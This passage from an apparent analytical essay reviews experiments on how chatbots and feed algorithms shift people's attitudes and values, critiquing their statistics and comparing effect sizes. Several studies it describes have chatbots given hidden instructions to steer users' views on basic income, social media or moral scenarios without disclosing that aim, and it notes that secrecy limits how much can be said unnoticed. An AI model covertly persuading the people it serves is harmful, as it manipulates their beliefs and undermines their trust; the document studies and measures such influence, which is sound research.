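Each of these can apply to the end of a period or to every step within it, and an auditor can sum the bounds as well as the distances. Only the messages Ruth has already received can have affected her. If her 100 messages arrive evenly over four months, the limits at the end of each month are therefore 0.11, 0.16, 0.19 and 0.22, and the summed difference is at most about 0.69.

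Even summing the distances between the monthly distributions can miss a change in how individuals' values move over time. Suppose that under the baseline half the people stay at 0.4 all year and half stay at 0.6, while with the assistant everyone switches between the two each month, with half starting at each. Every month's distribution is the same under both policies, so the distances sum to zero, even though the assistant has made stable values fluctuate. Researchers can detect this without knowing anyone's counterfactual, but only if they survey the same people each month instead of drawing a fresh sample.

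## How far AI systems have moved people's values in experiments

Researchers have run several randomised trials with chatbots and social media feeds. Most report effects in standard deviations, a unit that depends on how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations would move a person in the middle of the range past about 1 per cent of other people, and a shift of 0.36 past about 14 per cent. One recent experiment produced effects close to both sizes, on the same topic and among people from the same sample.

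### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it and were paid for tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other 1,738 used the ordinary version, and 632 of them were assigned to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

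The covert version could raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the discussion had already turned to a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about money and work, both of which should make persuasion easier.

After eight weeks, the covert version had moved attitudes 0.034 standard deviations towards the side it argued (95 per cent interval about 0 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. The covert version would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero, and the open conversation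 would have changed it by 21 points.

The researchers scored each person by how far they moved towards the side opposed to their original view. This prevents much of the cancellation that can make an average effect look like zero. The covert version moved opponents of basic income towards it by 0.057 and supporters away from it by 0.022. Because there were nearly twice as many supporters as opponents, a study that measured only average support would have found a change of less than 0.01.

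People with the covert version were more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They used it just as much during the study but were less willing to continue afterwards.

### Assignment and exposure

The figure of 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between randomly assigned groups whether or not each person received the treatment. It is the right figure for estimating what would happen if a company gave its assistant these instructions, but a poor guide to how a covert argument affects someone who encounters one, because basic income never came up in conversation for 40 per cent of the covert group.

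If the instructions had no effect on those people, the other 60 per cent account for the whole average:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

Velez and colleagues make a similar calculation with a stricter definition of exposure, counting only people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. Dividing by 0.51 instead of 0.60 gives an effect of 0.068, with an interval from 0 to 0.136.

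Both calculations assume that the instructions affected people only through the kind of exposure being counted. If hedged remarks about basic income also moved people, 0.068 is too high, because the calculation attributes the effect of those remarks to the smaller group who heard a clear argument. Even 0.068 is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure can't fully explain the small result.

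More exposure did little to increase the effect, at least within the range the study covered. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations under the hidden instructions to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of people with the highest predictions averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but the effect on the first group was no larger. This is weak evidence about heavy exposure, since even that group averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks.

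Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023, though each survey included only one of the three questions in the final measure.

### Both groups used AI

The trial compares two AI policies, not AI with no AI. Both groups used a chatbot for three months, so the difference between them leaves out any effect they shared. The trial therefore shows that one restrained instruction adds little to an assistant's influence, but it doesn't show that assistants have little influence. In Ruth's case, the equivalent would be comparing her assistant with the same assistant without one line of its instructions.

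The comparison for the open conversation has the same limit, because people in the control group also talked to a chatbot at the end, about their impressions of autumn.

A pilot on the same platform compared two other AI policies and followed people for longer. Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 people to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot, which was randomly instructed either to argue covertly that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. While the instructions were in force, the one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. Three weeks later the gap was 0.10, and nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers preregistered their analysis of the main experiment but not of the pilot.

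Nobody knows whether the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded in the same way. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

### Moral judgements and regression to the mean

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports larger changes, which lasted two weeks, in a much smaller experiment. In it, 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each one, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to shift the rating without revealing its aim. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

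The table gives average ratings for the 26 people who provided follow-up ratings and whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions.

| What the chatbot did | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatted about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the last two ratings did not differ significantly in either direction, so the evidence supports at most the claim that the effect persisted.

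Even persistence is hard to establish, because the first rating determined which way the chatbot argued. It argued for leniency if a participant rated a scenario above 5, and for strictness if they rated it below 5. Some high ratings are high partly by chance. A participant may have been in a severe mood or misread the scenario, and will probably give a lower rating next time whatever anyone says to them. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. This effect, called regression to the mean, moves ratings in the same direction the chatbot was pushing.

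Its size depends on how closely repeated ratings agree. If the overall average is m and two ratings of the same scenario correlate at r, then

expected later rating = m + r × (first rating − m)

Suppose that m is 5.5 and r is 0.8. Without any persuasion, scenarios that started at 7.49 would fall to about 7.09, and those that started at 3.19 would rise to about 3.65. The fall is as large as the shift the researchers observed right after the conversations about leniency.

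They reply by splitting the control scenarios in the same way, into those people first rated above 5 and those they first rated below 5. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes of neutral chat, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about did. This is a good answer for the immediate effect. People can remember a rating they gave five minutes ago, so there is little room for chance variation.

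The reply is weaker for the two-week effect. Between the second rating and the third, at the follow-up, ratings of the high-rated control scenarios fell significantly, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. Ratings of the scenarios on which the chatbot had argued for leniency did not change, and the researchers conclude that the persuasion had lasted. But if only the control ratings fell, the gap between the two sets shrank. The researchers compared the second rating with the third, but they would need to compare the first with the third to find out how much of the effect remained.

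The evidence for a lasting effect is stronger in the strict direction, though it comes from only 26 people. With an average rating of 5.5, regression to the mean alone could explain the follow-up rating for leniency if repeated ratings correlated at about 0.74, which is quite plausible. It could explain the rise from 3.19 to 4.67 in the strict direction only if the correlation were as low as 0.36.

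The study's overall measure of persuasion has a related fault. For the scenarios the chatbot argued about, it counts movement towards the chatbot's side as positive, so falls from high ratings and rises from low ones both add to the total. For the control scenarios, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so the same changes cancel out. Regression to the mean would therefore make the chatbot look persuasive even if it had persuaded nobody.

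Velez and colleagues also argued against people's starting views, but they scored both groups by the same rule, so regression to the mean affects both equally and doesn't change the difference between them. Experimenters could also avoid the problem by choosing the direction of persuasion at random, as the Hong Kong chatbot did when the first rating was exactly 5.

### Conversations with no persuasive aim

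An assistant can also shift people's values without being told to persuade them. *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the study that found a brief move towards personal concerns, is the clearest test. In it, 200 US adults each worked through three dilemmas that other people had posted online, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. They wrote advice on each one and then completed part of a standard values questionnaire, which asks people how much they resemble the people described in short portraits.

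For the second dilemma, 150 of the 200 participants had a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 per model. The researchers told the models to help people think but never to recommend anything, and their instructions named no values. The remaining 50 participants read a fixed summary of considerations that the same models had helped write. Compared with those readers, people who had a conversation shifted towards personal concerns by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, mainly because they gave more importance to self-enhancement values such as personal success. All three models moved people in much the same direction.

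By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero. But the groups were small, so the study could reliably detect a difference between two models only if it was at least about 0.37 points on the six-point scale. It could easily have missed a small lasting change. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the summary, so the effect of talking to a model can't be separated from the effect of thinking for longer. The control group read AI-written text, so this study also compares two uses of AI.

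*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* examines a different kind of preference, about whom people talk to about personal matters. In two of its experiments, with 944 people in the main analysis, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human. The researchers then assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose AI in future, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

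Before the conversation, about 68 per cent of the AI group and 62 per cent of the human group had already chosen AI, by the researchers' counts. Preference for AI therefore rose by about 2 points among people who talked to an AI and fell by about 17 points among people who talked to a stranger. These changes are approximate because the questions before and after differed slightly. Most of the gap seems to come from people finding a human stranger less uncomfortable to talk to than they had feared, rather than from AI drawing people in. Afterwards, they rated human listeners as much less judgemental than they had expected.

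The month-long study with OpenAI covers a more realistic period. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (People could choose both.) These are before-and-after figures and could include natural change. The randomised comparison is between topics of conversation:

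| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

Personal conversations thus increased the preference for AI by about 13 percentage points more than non-personal ones did. The study again has no group without AI. It also doesn't report an intention-to-treat effect for everyone who enrolled, because the researchers excluded people who skipped too many daily tasks or surveys, and only 981 of 2,539 people remained. The groups already differed by 11 points before the first conversation, which is more than chance usually produces in groups of a few hundred. The analysis adjusts for people's initial preferences, but it can't adjust for every other way the people who stayed in each group may have differed.

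### Switching a feed on and off

Many experiments on influence take a system away from people who already use it and look for a change. This measures how the system has changed them only if removing it undoes that change. Experiments with social media feeds suggest that removal may not undo it.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users of X to keep to one of two randomly assigned feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The platform's algorithmic feed selected and reordered posts and added some from accounts the user didn't follow, while the chronological feed showed posts from followed accounts in the order they were posted. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching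 the algorithm on and switching it off.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off had no comparable effect. The table gives intention-to-treat effects in percentage points. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the second column would match the first with the signs changed.

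| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The last row suggests a reason. The algorithmic feed introduced people to conservative activists, and some users began to follow them and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Their chronological feed therefore differed from the one they would have had if they had never used the algorithm. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models the switch to a chronological feed in a similar way. Its simulated users can see only accounts they have already reposted, so without the algorithm they spread their attention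 more evenly among those accounts but don't return to an earlier set.

In an earlier experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues point out that an algorithm could have changed people's views long before such a study began, in which case removing it would still show no effect.

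The asymmetry has other possible explanations. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default, so the two experiments may have measured effects on different kinds of people. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra says that personality or firmer political leanings could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a change. X also had its own mix of content in 2023, and another platform's algorithm might move people in a different direction or not at all. But the accounts people went on following are direct evidence of persistent effects.

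Gauthier and colleagues cite another independent experiment on X, in which a browser extension left the algorithm on but moved posts up or down the feed if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. This changed how warmly people felt towards the opposing party, whereas switching the whole algorithm on or off had no significant effect on those feelings.

### Giving the same person both policies

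Crossover experiments will underestimate an effect that outlasts the policy that caused it. In these experiments, each person gets both policies in turn, with half starting on policy A and half on policy B. Researchers compare each person with themselves, which removes the lasting differences between people that make other trials noisy.

Suppose that an algorithm shifts people's views by e while it runs, and that a fraction c of the shift remains after it stops. People who have the algorithm second move from 0 to e, so their views differ by e between the two periods. People who have it first go from e to c × e, a difference of only e − ce. The average over both groups is

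estimated effect = e × (1 − c/2)

The estimate is correct if nothing carries over, but it is half the true effect if the whole shift does. In that case, an algorithm that moves people by 0.12 would appear to move them by 0.06, and repeating the cycle would shrink the estimate further because nobody's views change again after the first exposure.

The shift in value priorities had largely disappeared by the next task, so a short break between the two policies might be enough for it. A two-week break might not be enough for moral judgements, and the pilot on social media suggests that some attitudes take more than a month to return to where they were. When researchers don't know how quickly an effect fades, the safe option is to compare people who started on different policies, using only data from the first period. This gives up the main advantage of a crossover design, which is that each person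 can be compared with themselves.

Companies face the same problem when they measure an assistant's influence by withdrawing it from a sample of users, because the test misses any lasting change the assistant has already made. A better test would randomise people before they first use the assistant, but this becomes harder as fewer people remain who have never used an assistant.

### Why some effects are ten times larger than others

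Part of the difference between studies comes from the units they use. The moral-judgement experiment reports standardised effects of 0.7 to 2.3, far larger than 0.034. But these were calculated within groups of scenarios that all started on the same side of the scale, where ratings vary little. In the experiment's pilot, ratings of a single scenario had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points across people. Divided by that figure, the immediate shifts of 0.39 and 1.25 points are about 0.16 and 0.51 standard deviations, which is roughly comparable to the other studies.

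| Influence | Compared with | Shift, in standard deviations | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing remarks on basic income | Ordinary chatbot | 0.034 (0.068 if exposed) | End of eight weeks |
| Algorithmic feed on X | Chronological feed | 0.12 | End of seven weeks |
| Argument for leniency | Neutral chat | 0.16 | Within minutes |
| Covert case for social media | Balanced chatbot | 0.17, falling to 0.03 | During the pilot, then nine weeks after it |
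| Open argument about basic income | Chat about autumn | 0.36 | Within minutes |
| Neutral help with a dilemma | Reading AI-written text | 0.37 to 0.51, falling to about 0 | Within minutes, then after the next task |
| Argument for strictness | Neutral chat | 0.51 | Within minutes |

Nearly all the larger effects come from short conversations that researchers arranged and followed immediately with a survey. In ordinary use, the subject may not come up, and the survey may follow days later. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.099, almost three times the overall figure, among people for whom the subject had a chance to come up within 24 hours of the final survey. These people were not a random sample, so timing may not explain the larger effect, but the result is consistent with an effect that fades.

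The content of a conversation probably matters more than whether people know its purpose. The covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per relevant conversation, while the open chatbot wrote 212. People easily recognised that the open chatbot was meant to persuade them, but it still moved them far more. The covert case for social media, made in conversations where people had agreed to discuss the subject at length, had an effect between the two. Secrecy seems to limit persuasion mainly because an assistant can't say much without being noticed.

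Topic explains the differences less well, because the largest contrast occurs within a single topic. Even open conversations about basic income varied widely in their effects. In a test before the main study, with paid participants from an online panel, two models moved attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, well above the 0.36 that the researchers later found among people who had used the platform for months. Topic does seem to affect whether views change at all. On X, opinions about current events moved, but party allegiance did not. The University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may need much longer than a several-week experiment to shift.

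The large figures are not necessarily artefacts, and the small one does not apply to every case. The covert trial is the best guide to what happens when a company secretly adds one cause to an assistant's instructions, but a poor guide to how an assistant might influence someone who consults it at length about the matter in question, as Ruth does about work.

### Attitudes, moral judgements and values

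Most of these experiments measured something other than values, such as attitudes to policies. These attitudes combine values with beliefs about facts, and persuasion can change either. Someone who changes her mind about basic income may have learned something about its cost and still care about the same things as before. An assistant could also make a person care less about poverty without changing her answer to a question about basic income.

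Moral ratings come closer to measuring values, but they also depend on how a person understands the case. The Hong Kong chatbot argued for leniency by raising points such as the offender's motives and the pressure they were under. A participant might then judge a particular teacher less harshly without changing their view of hitting pupils in general. At follow-up, participants rated the same eight scenarios again, so the study can't show whether their standards had changed or only their view of those cases. A test with new scenarios that raised the same issues would be more informative. Ratings of how much punishment the offenders deserved also changed much less consistently, which is another reason to be cautious about the claim that the chatbot altered people's moral values.

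People's preference for discussing personal matters with an AI partly reflects what they think works. After five minutes with an AI, people rated it as more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, and those beliefs alone could explain why they were more willing to use it again. The preference also matters because it affects how much people use AI, and so how much opportunity AI has to influence them later. But participants only reported this preference, and the researchers did not track whom they actually turned to.

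The study of value priorities used the most direct measure, a questionnaire that psychologists designed to measure values. The study distinguishes the values that are active during a particular decision from a person's broader hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years, and it interprets its result as a change in the active values. It followed people for a single session, which typically lasted 29 minutes. Reported values can change for longer than that. In an earlier experiment cited in the study, a 30-minute exercise without AI had effects that were still detectable four weeks later.
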